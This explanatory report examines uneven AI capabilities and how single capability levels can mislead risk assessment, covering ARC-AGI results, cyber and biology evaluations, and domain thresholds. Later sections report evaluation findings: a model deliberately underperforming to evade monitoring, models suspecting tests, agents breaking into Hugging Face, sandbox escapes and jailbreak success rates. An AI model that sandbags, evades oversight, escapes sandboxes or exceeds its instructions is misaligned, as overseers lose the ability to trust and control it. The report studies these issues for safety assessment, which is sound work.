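The ARC-AGI series, run by the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation, provides the longest record of an AI weakness that people don't share. The second version uses coloured grids like the first, but its puzzles need more steps of reasoning, so an average one takes a person about 300 seconds instead of 30. The third version, described in the foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), is a set of simple games without instructions, so players have to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning.

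| Version | Introduced | Early AI result | Later AI result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | About 20% (2020 contest winner) | 97.5% (Claude Opus 5, July 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | 24% (2025 contest winner) | 90.4% (Claude Opus 5, July 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 0.5% (best model at launch) | 62.7% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |

The contest winners ran on limited computing power, so the first two rows somewhat overstate the progress of models. ARC Prize reported that Claude Opus 4.5, the best commercial model it had verified by December 2025, scored 37.6% on ARC-AGI-2. Even so, the best score more than doubled in about seven months, with Opus 5 reaching 90.4% in July 2026. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, published that same month, still listed ARC-AGI-2 as a test on which people were far ahead, with an AI score of 4.9% from the previous year.

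The gap between scores on the first two versions has narrowed as well. According to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 scored 93.0% on the first version and 68.8% on the second, while Opus 5 scored 97.5% and 90.4%. But ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that Opus 5 scored 30.2% on the third version, so it was nearly perfect at one kind of unfamiliar puzzle and poor at another.

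The gap between people and AI at launch was large, but smaller than it first appears. ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that every game can be solved by people, not that an average person would score 100%. The score depends on how few moves a player needs compared with people who finished the same level. OpenAI estimates from the official records of play that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games. OpenAI has an interest in a lower human score, and the official AI scores come from a different set of games. Still, 48% for people against 0.5% for AI is a fairer description of the gap than 100% against 0.5%.

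These results show that AI can overcome particular weaknesses within months. They are much worse evidence about how many weaknesses remain, because ARC Prize designs each version to test what current AI still can't do, so low first scores are partly a result of the design. The series could keep showing large gaps even if such gaps were becoming rare, and it would miss weaknesses unrelated to puzzles.

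The gains may also partly reflect training on puzzles like those in the test. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes how a developer could have a model generate millions of similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the reasoning that worked. It suggests that something like this happened with the first two versions of the benchmark, by accident or on purpose. When the foundation tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model correctly used ARC's code for matching numbers to colours, although nobody had given it the code.

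Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a tiny model trained only on ARC data, in a little over four hours on one chip. With two attempts at each puzzle, it solved about 76% of the first version's public puzzles but only about 17% of the second version's. The jaggedness index's formula would put its visual reasoning slightly above Gemini 3 Pro's and half a standard deviation above the average person's, even though it can't do anything except solve ARC puzzles. Leading models are very different systems, but a higher score in a weak domain doesn't by itself show that a model has become more broadly capable there.

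Similar doubts apply to the third version. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic hadn't explained Opus 5's jump and calls targeted training a plausible factor.

### The same model at 62.7% and 99.9%

By July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had solved a long-standing open problem in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game, yet it scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. This looked like a clear example of jaggedness.

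The harness was part of the explanation. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game afresh each turn. When the record grew too long, the harness also deleted the oldest part. After OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced deletion with compaction, which summarises the record instead, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

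The effect was even larger for GPT-6 Astra. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives a best score of 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness, which is the same for every company, and 99.9% with a Provider Adapter that uses OpenAI's own memory features. The 99.9% result was also cheaper. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with its reasoning effort set to "none", well above its score in the Standard harness at maximum effort.

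A profile could therefore show Astra as either only moderately good or almost perfect at unfamiliar games, and which is right depends on the comparison. The Standard harness is better for ranking models from different companies, because they all play under the same conditions. There is a good argument for using the adapter to compare a model with people, because human testers remembered what they had been thinking one move earlier. With the adapter, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

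Mixing results from the two harnesses makes progress look larger than it was. According to The Next Web, many outlets, itself included, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. On the same harness, the figures are 62.7% and 7.8%. A jaggedness index that combined results from different harnesses would have the same flaw, and it might fall only because someone had given the model a better memory.

### What makes models uneven?

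Gaps in training data are the best-demonstrated cause of unevenness, because a researcher can create them on purpose in a small model. In *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*, Bhatia (2026) trained a small model from scratch on a million solutions to the 15 puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a grid until they are in order. The model solved 99.9% of new, randomly scrambled boards. But on a board one move from finished, it made a few moves and then lost by trying to move a tile that couldn't move. It also lost on a board that was already solved, and it assigned its first wrong moves a probability of over 97%.

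Only about one random board in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so a million random boards would probably include no easy ones. Every solution in the training data passed through a board one move from the end, but that position appeared only at the end of a long game, never at the start. A child finds the one-move board easy because it needs the least work, whereas the model's success depended on how closely the board resembled its training data.

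It's unclear how far this extends to the leading models, whose training data includes much of what people have written. Simple cases are often common there, but people rarely write down what everybody knows, such as that a car has to be at the car wash to be washed, and this may leave a similar gap in the data. Companies keep their training data secret, so outsiders usually can't check whether a particular failure involves something missing from it.

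A model may also learn only the part of a skill that its training rewards. Tsiokos (2026), in *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*, built a task in which small networks read records that add up to five sums, then forecast the next board. The forecast depends only on the first sum and on a switch that earlier boards turn on or off. Tsiokos could read the first sum from the trained networks' internal activity with 97–98% accuracy, but the other four with only 5–10%.

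Their average error was tiny, but on some specially constructed sequences their forecasts were off by about 0.25. That is the full difference between the two possible correct forecasts, so it was as if the network's forecasts matched the wrong switch position. The network also tended to misread boards whose first sum was near a cut-off between categories. Feeding a learned version of the sums into the forecast reduced the misreadings, but some failures remained even with exact sums. Tsiokos says it remains to be tested whether larger systems work the same way.

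The most popular explanation for unevenness in the leading models is Karpathy's, that companies train hardest on tasks where a computer can check the answer. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper adds that a model needs enough knowledge of the field. Collecting the knowledge and building the checks are expensive, so progress follows investment. This fits the fact that models are better at mathematics than at work that requires judgment, though checkable tasks also make convenient benchmarks, so progress on them is easier to see. Outsiders can't rerun a company's training with the effort spread differently to find out how much that matters.

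Shu and Wei (2026), in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation*, express this explanation mathematically. They treat training as distributing a limited amount of change to the model across its abilities, and prove that concentrating this change on some abilities makes the gains uneven. The proof assumes that an ability's gain roughly follows its share of the change. Most of a sceptic's doubts would concern this assumption, and the paper has no experiments. The paper does allow for cases where training one ability also improves another. It is mainly useful for its predictions, such as that a larger model trained towards the same narrow goal will improve overall but remain uneven.

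### Will it last?

Morris and colleagues expect jaggedness to last, but they acknowledge the opposite view, that it is temporary and that a sufficiently advanced system could teach itself whatever it lacked.

The ARC results give the second view some support. Before launching the third version, ARC Prize expected models to need many more moves than people even when they won, but Astra's results disproved this within six months. The foundation is considering open-ended innovation and self-improving AI for its next tests, neither of which most people find easy. Perhaps there are fewer and fewer short puzzles that ordinary people can solve and the best models can't.

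If Burnham's "contingent" view is right, however, skills that nobody pays to improve could stay weak for a long time. Mollick's trial of Fable 5.2 also suggests that some weaknesses are now in taste and judgment, which are harder to measure.

The two sides may partly mean different things by jaggedness. Suppose a future system is slightly better than people at chores and vastly better at mathematics. It no longer fails at anything people find easy, so in the everyday sense its jaggedness has gone. By Morris and colleagues' definition it is still jagged, because its pattern of strengths differs from the human one. Their index, J, would depend on the clipping limit, and would be zero if the system scored above that limit on every task, however large the differences beyond it.

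Lewis gives a reason to expect jaggedness in this broader sense to last. People's abilities vary along one line and models' abilities along another. The two lines match poorly, and neither has to be the correct one. Lewis suggests that a bat scientist would be impressed by human vision and disappointed by human biosonar. There is no obvious reason for models to develop a human pattern of abilities unless developers train them to have one.

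Researchers could use data to settle the everyday question of whether AI will stop failing at things that people find easy. They would need to fix a large set of tasks in advance, chosen because people do them and not because models fail at them, and keep the tasks secret so that companies couldn't train on them. The same groups of people would have to attempt all the tasks, and each new generation of models would have to attempt them in the same harness. If the best model fell below the median person on fewer and fewer tasks, including those that no company had a reason to work on, jaggedness in this sense would be temporary. If the number shrank only where companies had invested, the remaining weaknesses would probably last until someone invested in removing them.

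## When does a single level make a system look safer than it is?

An uneven system can look safer than it is when the harm depends on its strongest skill but its level reflects its average or weakest skill. To spot such cases, an official has to ask how the harm would come about.

### Peak, floor or average?

A system's peak performance matters when one success is enough, its floor when every step must succeed, and its average when errors even out. Coey (2026) argues for the first two in *On Jaggedness*. A mathematician who wants a proof can ignore a hundred wrong attempts if one is right and easy to check. A company whose chatbot talks to millions of people has to worry about even one conversation that tips a user into psychosis. The average suits a shop that forecasts demand for a thousand products, because it will order too much of some and too little of others, and its profit depends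 on the typical error.

Suppose a system succeeds 90% of the time at four skills and 20% of the time at a fifth, for an average of 76%. Its chance of success is 13% (0.9⁴ × 0.2) on a job that needs all five skills, and over 99.9% on a job that needs only one of the five to succeed. The lowest rate, 20%, only approximates the first result, and the highest, 90%, only approximates the second, but each is much closer than the average.

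The right statistic also depends on who is using it. A company that buys an AI system to defend its network should look at the system's weakest capability, because an attacker needs only one way in. A government that worries about criminals using the same system should look at its strongest capability, because that may be enough for an attack to succeed.

Cautious people often prefer to judge a system by its worst performance. Coey points out that this makes progress look slow, because every model so far makes basic mistakes on some tasks. But by the time a very uneven system's weakest skill reaches human level, its other skills will be far beyond that level. Coey therefore calls worst-case scoring "a lagging indicator, closer to the opposite of caution". That is right for harms that need only one strong skill, but an airline deciding whether to let a system fly its planes should still wait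 until the system's worst performance is good enough.

### People and tools fill the gaps

A system with a low overall level can still be dangerous in what it does best, because people or tools can supply the skills it lacks. Coey built a simple model of this to explain economic benefits, but it applies equally to harm. In the model, a job needs several skills, and the chance of finishing it is the product of the chances of succeeding at each. If the job can be split up, each part goes to whoever is better at it. The figures here are again invented.

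| | Skill 1 | Skill 2 | Skill 3 | Whole job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 90% | 90% | 10% | 8% |
| Person alone | 20% | 30% | 90% | 5% |
| Both together | 90% | 90% | 90% | 73% |

Using the AI would make a person who is bad at the first two skills and good at the third about 13 times as likely to succeed. But an evaluator who tested only the AI would find that it nearly always failed. That result and the AI's floor of 10% would look equally reassuring.

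In the model, the work divides neatly and the person knows which parts to hand over to the AI. Coey grants that some jobs are too messy to fit the model. Somebody who can't tell the AI's good answers from its bad ones may gain very little.

Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that the AI Security Institute found AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a workable laboratory protocol as the internet alone did. Experts benefit too. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi quotes Anthropic's account of an exercise on phages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. Of the 16 participants, 13 thought they could not have completed the task in 16 hours without Claude Mythos 5.2. But no team's plan has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment" in the model's work,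 such as overrating how new an idea was. The participants presumably had some of the judgment the model lacked, but they didn't make up for all of its mistakes.

Tools can fill gaps in a system's capabilities faster than people can. A better harness alone raised GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 from moderate to almost perfect. A reassuring level based on tests with a basic harness may therefore be accurate only until somebody writes a better harness.

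### Three successes in ten

Repeated attempts are the other route from a peak to a hazard. If a system succeeds with probability p on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in n independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A system that succeeds in 30% of attempts has a 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%, chance of at least one success in ten attempts. At a 5% success rate, the chance is still 95% over 60 attempts. An attacker who can keep trying may therefore need only a 30% success rate, which would be a failing mark in most exams.

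The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, meaning that a failure on one doesn't make failure on the next more likely. This is doubtful when the same model attacks the same target, since GPT-5 tended to either always succeed or always fail at a given METR task. In the extreme case, a system with a 30% success rate always breaks into three targets in ten and never into the other seven. Ten attempts on one target then have a 30% chance of success, the same as a single attempt. But an attacker who doesn't care which company they break into can try ten different targets, and if the targets' weaknesses are unrelated, the chance of at least one success is again 97%.

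Retrying also helps an attacker less when a failed attempt can prevent further ones. Suppose that each attempt has a 30% chance of success, and each failure has a 50% chance of alerting a defender who then permanently shuts the attacker out. Even with unlimited attempts, the attacker's chance of ever succeeding is 0.3 / (1 − 0.7 × 0.5), or about 46%. Good monitoring can therefore greatly reduce the risk even if it doesn't make any individual attempt harder.

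### The cyber evidence

The figure of three in ten comes from a real test, described in the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026). The test simulated an attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. It completed 22 steps on average, so its seven failed attempts typically ended a little over halfway. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps.

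The 97% is a rough estimate. With only ten attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be from about 7% to 65%, so the chance of at least one success in ten further independent attempts could be from about 50% to almost 100%.

Mythos Preview also failed a second simulation, of the kind of systems that run industrial equipment. The institute noted that the model had got stuck in the ordinary office-computing parts of the simulation, so the failure showed little about its skill with industrial systems. Someone scoring the model by its weakest result might still have concluded that factories were safe from it.

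By May, the AI Security Institute had tested a newer version of the same model. The institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version completed the first simulation in 6 of 10 attempts and the second in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also completed the first in 3 of 10 attempts. A level recorded under the name "Claude Mythos Preview" in April would have needed revising within weeks.

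Both simulations were easier than an attack on a well-run organisation. The institute's staff had directed the model and given it access to the network, no defenders were active, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself, but could not say whether it would succeed against strong defences.

Mythos Preview also did better the more computing the institute paid for. In *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, Willison (2026) reports the writer Drew Breunig's conclusion that defenders will have to spend more on finding flaws than attackers spend on exploiting them. Repeated attempts can therefore help either side. A software company can search its own code for flaws before release, but a small hospital that never installs updates doesn't benefit from that.

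On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had critical cyber capabilities. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity, the company's first model at that level. In expert-led tests, Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. The rating is OpenAI's own judgment, though it also obliged the company to delay and restrict its product.

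The repeated-attempts calculation also applies to safeguards. When OpenAI tested tricks for getting forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each request had an independent 8.5% chance of working, someone who made ten would have a 59% chance of getting help at least once. Real requests aren't independent, since some tricks always fail. OpenAI also trained Astra to be more cautious with accounts it considers risky, which should make an attacker's tenth attempt harder than the first. Even so, the 91.5% figure is too reassuring if it is read as the chance of stopping an attacker who can keep trying.

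### How domain thresholds avoid averaging

A domain threshold is a capability line set for one hazard, such as cyberattack, that triggers safeguards when a model crosses it. The developer describes the capability that would make the hazard serious, tests for it, and applies specified protections if the model has it. A cautious developer also applies them when the tests are inconclusive. Weakness in other areas doesn't affect the result, so Astra would have needed the same cyber safeguards even if it had been unable to read a clock.

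A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. The second is that it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target from start to finish, given only a general goal. The first mainly tests a model's peak ability, while the second also requires planning and persistence, so a model that is very good at finding flaws but loses track of long tasks might meet only the first.

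When Astra crossed the line, the safeguards covered both criminals using the model and the model exceeding its instructions. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists tighter isolation during development, monitoring of the model's reasoning and actions, and an alignment check that a model must pass before staff can use it. (Alignment here means whether the model reliably acts as its developers intend.)

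Anthropic gives each model several verdicts. In its *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which share one underlying model, it judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic training to make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also judged that the model did not cross the next threshold, which is about replacing the rare experts needed to develop new weapons. Anthropic rated the risk from automated AI research as low, and raised its rating for the risk of catastrophic misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low". An average of these verdicts would be of little use. The weapons thresholds also account for people filling gaps in the model's abilities, because they concern what someone can do with the model's help.

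A single level for the model behind November's Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 would be the same for both versions, although Mythos would be more useful to a criminal. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that they too are one model, with stronger safeguards in Fable. Fable is open to everyone, while Mythos is for organisations that Anthropic has vetted. When Fable's filters block a request, an older model answers instead, Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

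Overall rankings are no better at identifying which models need restrictions. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that in November Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis index with 65, while OpenAI limited its specialist model GPT-6 Cyber to approved security customers. GPT-6 Cyber and Astra are both rated Critical. The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber, без участия человека находящую уязвимости* reports that GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5% on a test of cyberattack skills, compared with 42.4% for Astra.

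### What the thresholds miss

A threshold reduces the evidence on one hazard to a yes or a no, so it can hide how close a model is to the threshold. Anthropic's threshold for AI research concerns AI help that doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. thezvi cites an estimate of 1.88 times the normal pace, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.62 to 2.28, and argues that Anthropic couldn't confidently place Mythos 5.2 below 2. The estimate involved a newer internal model, so it doesn't establish whether Mythos 5.2 is below 2. But the threshold groups a model that speeds up research 1.9 times with one that speeds it up 1.1 times, and an official would want to know which one a company has.

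In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The card for Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, put that model below the threshold, with some uncertainty. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that Anthropic told investors the next day that it had met the threshold, based on the models it expected to build. As Zinner points out, both statements can be true, since one is about a particular model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. Someone who had read only the card would still have been less concerned than they should have been.

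A risk assessment can also rely on an overall level when it compares one model with another. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 began its risk assessment by noting that the model was "not more capable overall" than Fable 5, which the company had already judged to pose very low alignment risk. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 had made a similar comparison in June. This is a reasonable starting point, because benchmark scores tend to rise together, and Anthropic also ran separate tests on both models. The comparison alone would not justify skipping those tests, since a model with a lower overall level can still be better at the skill that matters.

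Some hazards have no threshold. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in 2025, so one of its models could become far more persuasive without crossing any threshold in the company's framework. Anthropic's argument about misaligned behaviour in its *Risk Report* (2026) depends partly on the company having thought of the right dangers. One of the argument's eight main claims is that Anthropic's "threat modeling is sufficient". Outsiders can criticise the list of dangers, but no test result can prove that it is complete.

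Separate thresholds can also miss dangers that need several moderate skills together. Morris and colleagues note that complex catastrophic acts rarely depend on one narrow skill. Suppose a fraud campaign needs a system to write convincing messages, imitate voices and keep track of hundreds of victims, each at level 3 out of 5, and the developer has set an alarm at level 4 for each skill. A system that scores 3 on all three skills can run the campaign without setting off an alarm, while one that scores a 5 and two 1s sets off an alarm even though it can't run the campaign. The best remedy is to test the whole job, as the AI Security Institute does with its simulated networks.

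All of these methods depend on models performing as well as they can when tested. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 were more likely than other recent Claude models to voice suspicion that they were being tested. OpenAI found that Astra, when pushed to evade monitoring, could deliberately do badly on a test without being caught. Neither finding shows that a model has hidden a dangerous skill from its developer, but a model that did so would look safer than it is, whether it was judged by a threshold or by an overall level.

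### Could unevenness make AI safer?

Morris and colleagues suggest that a very uneven system may be less likely to escape human control. It may lack the breadth to carry out a complicated plan alone, so it keeps needing people, who then have chances to notice a problem and stop it. A more even system has fewer gaps. For this kind of risk, the warning sign would be improvement in a system's weakest abilities, and exceptional coding ability might matter much less. Morris and colleagues add that a system whose weakest abilities are still at the "Emerging" level probably can't have much effect on society, because that takes at least some memory and planning.

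The calculation for chained steps supports this. The hypothetical AI with two strong skills and one weak one finished only 8% of its jobs when working alone. If the weak skill were planning or concealment, the system would be bad at carrying out a conspiracy.

Morris and colleagues describe a "Golem Problem", named after the clay servant of Jewish legend. A system may have superhuman skill in a narrow field but lack the common sense to use it safely, so it pursues a narrow goal without anticipating the consequences. It could do serious damage even if it had no plan to escape human control.

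Something like this happened in July 2026, when OpenAI agents working on a cyber evaluation broke into the AI company Hugging Face. They didn't need to be good at everything to harm an outside company. It is less clear whether they lacked common sense, since they may have known the break-in was forbidden and gone ahead anyway.

Great skill doesn't have to come with poor judgment. OpenAI later built traps based on the incident, and GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, took the bait in 56% of tests, while the more capable Astra never did. Anthropic placed its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox (an isolated test environment) and mostly gave them tasks they could solve only by escaping. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of cases, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. These trends are encouraging, though models may behave better when they suspect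 they are being tested.

Morris and colleagues say that unevenness arguably makes systems safer, and they call for research on this, but nobody has yet tested it directly. The benefit is most plausible for a system acting alone over a long period. Unevenness gives no protection against misuse, because a criminal can supply the plan, and little protection against a short, destructive accident.

The protection may not last either. Coey expects developers to build sequences of tasks that avoid AI's weak points, because they can make money by letting it work unsupervised. Weaknesses can also vanish within months, as the ARC-AGI results showed. An official worried about loss of control should therefore track a system's weakest skill among those it would need to act alone, such as planning, concealment and recovering from mistakes. The jaggedness index can't replace this, because it falls both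 when a system's weaknesses improve and when its strengths decline.

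## When does a single level make a system look more capable than it is?

A single level makes an uneven AI system look more capable than it is when the level reflects its strongest skills but the job depends on its weaker ones. The weak skills that may keep the system from causing harm on its own can then also keep it from doing the job. People tend to miss this because they read the level as they would a person's qualifications.

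When a person passes an exam, an employer can infer that they also have skills the exam didn't test. A law exam doesn't test whether candidates can notice that a client has contradicted herself, because nearly everyone who can pass the exam can do that too. An AI system may pass without such skills, so an employer can infer much less from the same mark.

### When the work differs from the benchmark

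Organisations often choose an AI system by its score on a public benchmark, but the benchmark's mix of tasks may differ from their own. In *Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, Gans (2026) argues that a system makes more errors in use than on the benchmark when it is worst at the tasks the organisation does most.

Both error rates are weighted averages of the same numbers. Let eᵢ be the system's error rate on one type of task, uᵢ that type's share of the organisation's work, and bᵢ its share of the benchmark. Then

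error in use − benchmark error = Σ(uᵢ × eᵢ) − Σ(bᵢ × eᵢ) = Σ((uᵢ − bᵢ) × eᵢ)

Suppose a benefits office wants a system to handle standard letters and disputed claims.

| | Error rate | Share of benchmark | Share of office's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard letters | 2% | 50% | 10% |
| Disputed claims | 30% | 50% | 90% |
| **Overall error rate** | | **16%** | **27.2%** |

Letters are a smaller share of the office's work than of the benchmark, which lowers the error rate by 0.8 points. Disputed claims are a larger share, which raises it by 12, for a net increase of 11.2 points. An office with the opposite mix, 90% letters, would have an error rate of 4.8%, so the same benchmark would make the system look worse than it is.

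How an office's mix of tasks compares with the benchmark's matters more than which task is most common. If disputed claims made up 95% of the benchmark, the error rate on it would be 28.6%, and the first office would have a slightly lower one.

The benchmark can also rank two systems in the wrong order and lead an official to buy the worse one for the office. A rival system that gets 15% of letters and 20% of disputed claims wrong would have a benchmark error rate of 17.5%, which is higher than the first system's. But it would make errors in only 19.5% of this office's work, compared with 27.2% for the first system.

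Gans adds that a public benchmark can understate the value of a targeted fix. Halving the first system's error rate on disputed claims would lower its overall error by 7.5 points on the benchmark but by 13.5 points at the office.

Existing benchmarks differ from real work. Zora Z. Wang and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford mapped examples from agent benchmarks onto statistics about American jobs. In *Toward Agent Benchmarks That Reflect Human Work*, they report that benchmarks measure only a narrow part of agents' ability to do economically valuable work.

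### Why users don't see the gaps

The benefits office could avoid most of the errors if its staff knew which claims the system would get wrong. Gans's other model, in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, concerns users who don't know where a system will make errors.

He compares an AI's knowledge to a bridge whose pylons are tasks the AI knows the answers to. For tasks between pylons, it estimates an answer from the nearest ones, so its errors are largest in the middle of a long span. If the bridge alternates between spans of 2 and 8 metres, the average span is 5 metres. But someone walking across spends 20% of the distance on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the average they experience is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8, or 6.8 metres. A walker who can tolerate an average of 6 metres would wrongly accept the bridge if they relied on the 5-metre figure. If the pylons stand at random places,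 the average span a walker experiences is twice the ordinary average.

Doubling the number of pylons shortens the spans to 1 and 4 metres, but the walker still covers 80% of the distance on the longer ones. In this model, a better AI system makes smaller errors everywhere but remains just as uneven in relative terms.

The bridge example exaggerates the problem for some users. A benchmark drawn from people's real questions would already include more from the long spans. Companies also train hardest on the tasks customers pay for, so popular tasks may have more pylons than rare ones.

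Users also have trouble telling which parts of a task a chatbot can do reliably, because it can sound equally confident whether it is right or wrong. If they could tell, they would use it for those parts and do the rest some other way. Learning where a system fails takes a lot of experience when its errors depend on many features of a task at once, and a new model may fail in different places.

The classic demonstration is a 2023 study of 758 consultants by Dell'Acqua and colleagues. The consultants did better work with AI on tasks that suited the model. But on one task, which the researchers had chosen to be beyond the model's abilities, consultants with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to be right than those without. Many of these skilled professionals, working on realistic business problems, failed to notice that the model wasn't suited to the task. Because the researchers chose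 the task for this purpose, the 19-point difference doesn't measure how often such losses happen in ordinary work.

### Beginners in a laboratory

A high score can mislead even when the test covers the relevant field. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). That result would have earned AI an expert grade in virology. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested how much this expertise helped beginners in a physical laboratory.

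They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to a group that could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and the other 76 to a group that could use only the internet. The models ran without their safety filters. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025 to work through laboratory tasks, with goals but no instructions. Three core tasks together modelled the making of a virus. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group they came from.

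Four people in the AI group completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). A difference of one person is too small to show that AI made people worse. The trial also can't rule out that AI helped, because with so few successes it had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect even if AI had doubled the odds of success.

Hong and colleagues therefore pooled the results of all five tasks in a later Bayesian analysis, which estimates how probable different effect sizes are. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% probability that the true figure lies between 0.74 and 2.62. For the core sequence, the estimate was 1.32, with a range from 0.69 to 2.35. The data are compatible with anything from a moderate handicap to a large improvement, though a modest improvement is the best guess. The AI group was also ahead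 at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers monitored.

The benefit was much clearer for tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, and beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores. AI models working alone often did better than the novices using AI. So "good at biology" covers at least two different abilities: answering a question and helping a beginner put the answer into practice.

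Between the second week and the eighth, participants in the AI group became less confident that AI was helping them, while those in the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, examined the AI group's conversations and notebooks and found that the advice was often wrong, so poor practical skill was not the beginners' only problem. One part of the work required only a computer, and the original records suggested that 56 people had got it right. The notebooks showed that only 29 had gone on to the practical work with choices that could have succeeded. Twelve of them succeeded, so the success rate at the practical stage may have been as high as 41%, rather than the 21% that the original count implied. The models' expert-level scores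 had not shown that their advice to beginners would often be wrong, or that advice alone has limits.

Experts expected AI to improve wet lab skills more than it did. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results. They included virologists, biosecurity experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions).

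| | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median of all forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Part of this mistake came from overrating beginners rather than AI. The virologists were furthest from the actual result, mostly for this reason. Their two medians imply that AI would make success only about 1.3 times as likely, close to the later Bayesian estimate. The superforecasters judged the difficulty of the work much better, but their medians imply that AI would double the success rate.

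### Good engineering, rejected papers

While the laboratory trial tested AI as an assistant, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested it as a researcher in its own right in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* Their method, which they call shadow evaluation, took the main research question from each of two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. An agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 of model use and separate credits for experiments. Researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

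The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. The people involved only made logistical fixes, extended the deadline and asked for clearer writing. Both reviewers were impressed by the literature surveys and said the agents' first ideas resembled their own. But they gave the papers 2 out of 6 ("Reject") and 1 out of 6 ("Strong Reject").

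The failures came from poor judgment about what to do next. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried a few unsuccessful ways of detecting a certain kind of change in data and concluded that no method of that type could work. An AI reviewer it consulted had pointed out this leap in logic. The agents responded to such criticism by adding caveats instead of rethinking the research, and both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

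Before the experiment, 11 collaborators answered a question about technical errors, and nine of them expected the agents to get stuck on such errors. Those nine underestimated the agents' engineering ability, but someone who had seen only the agents' engineering work would have overestimated how well they could do research.

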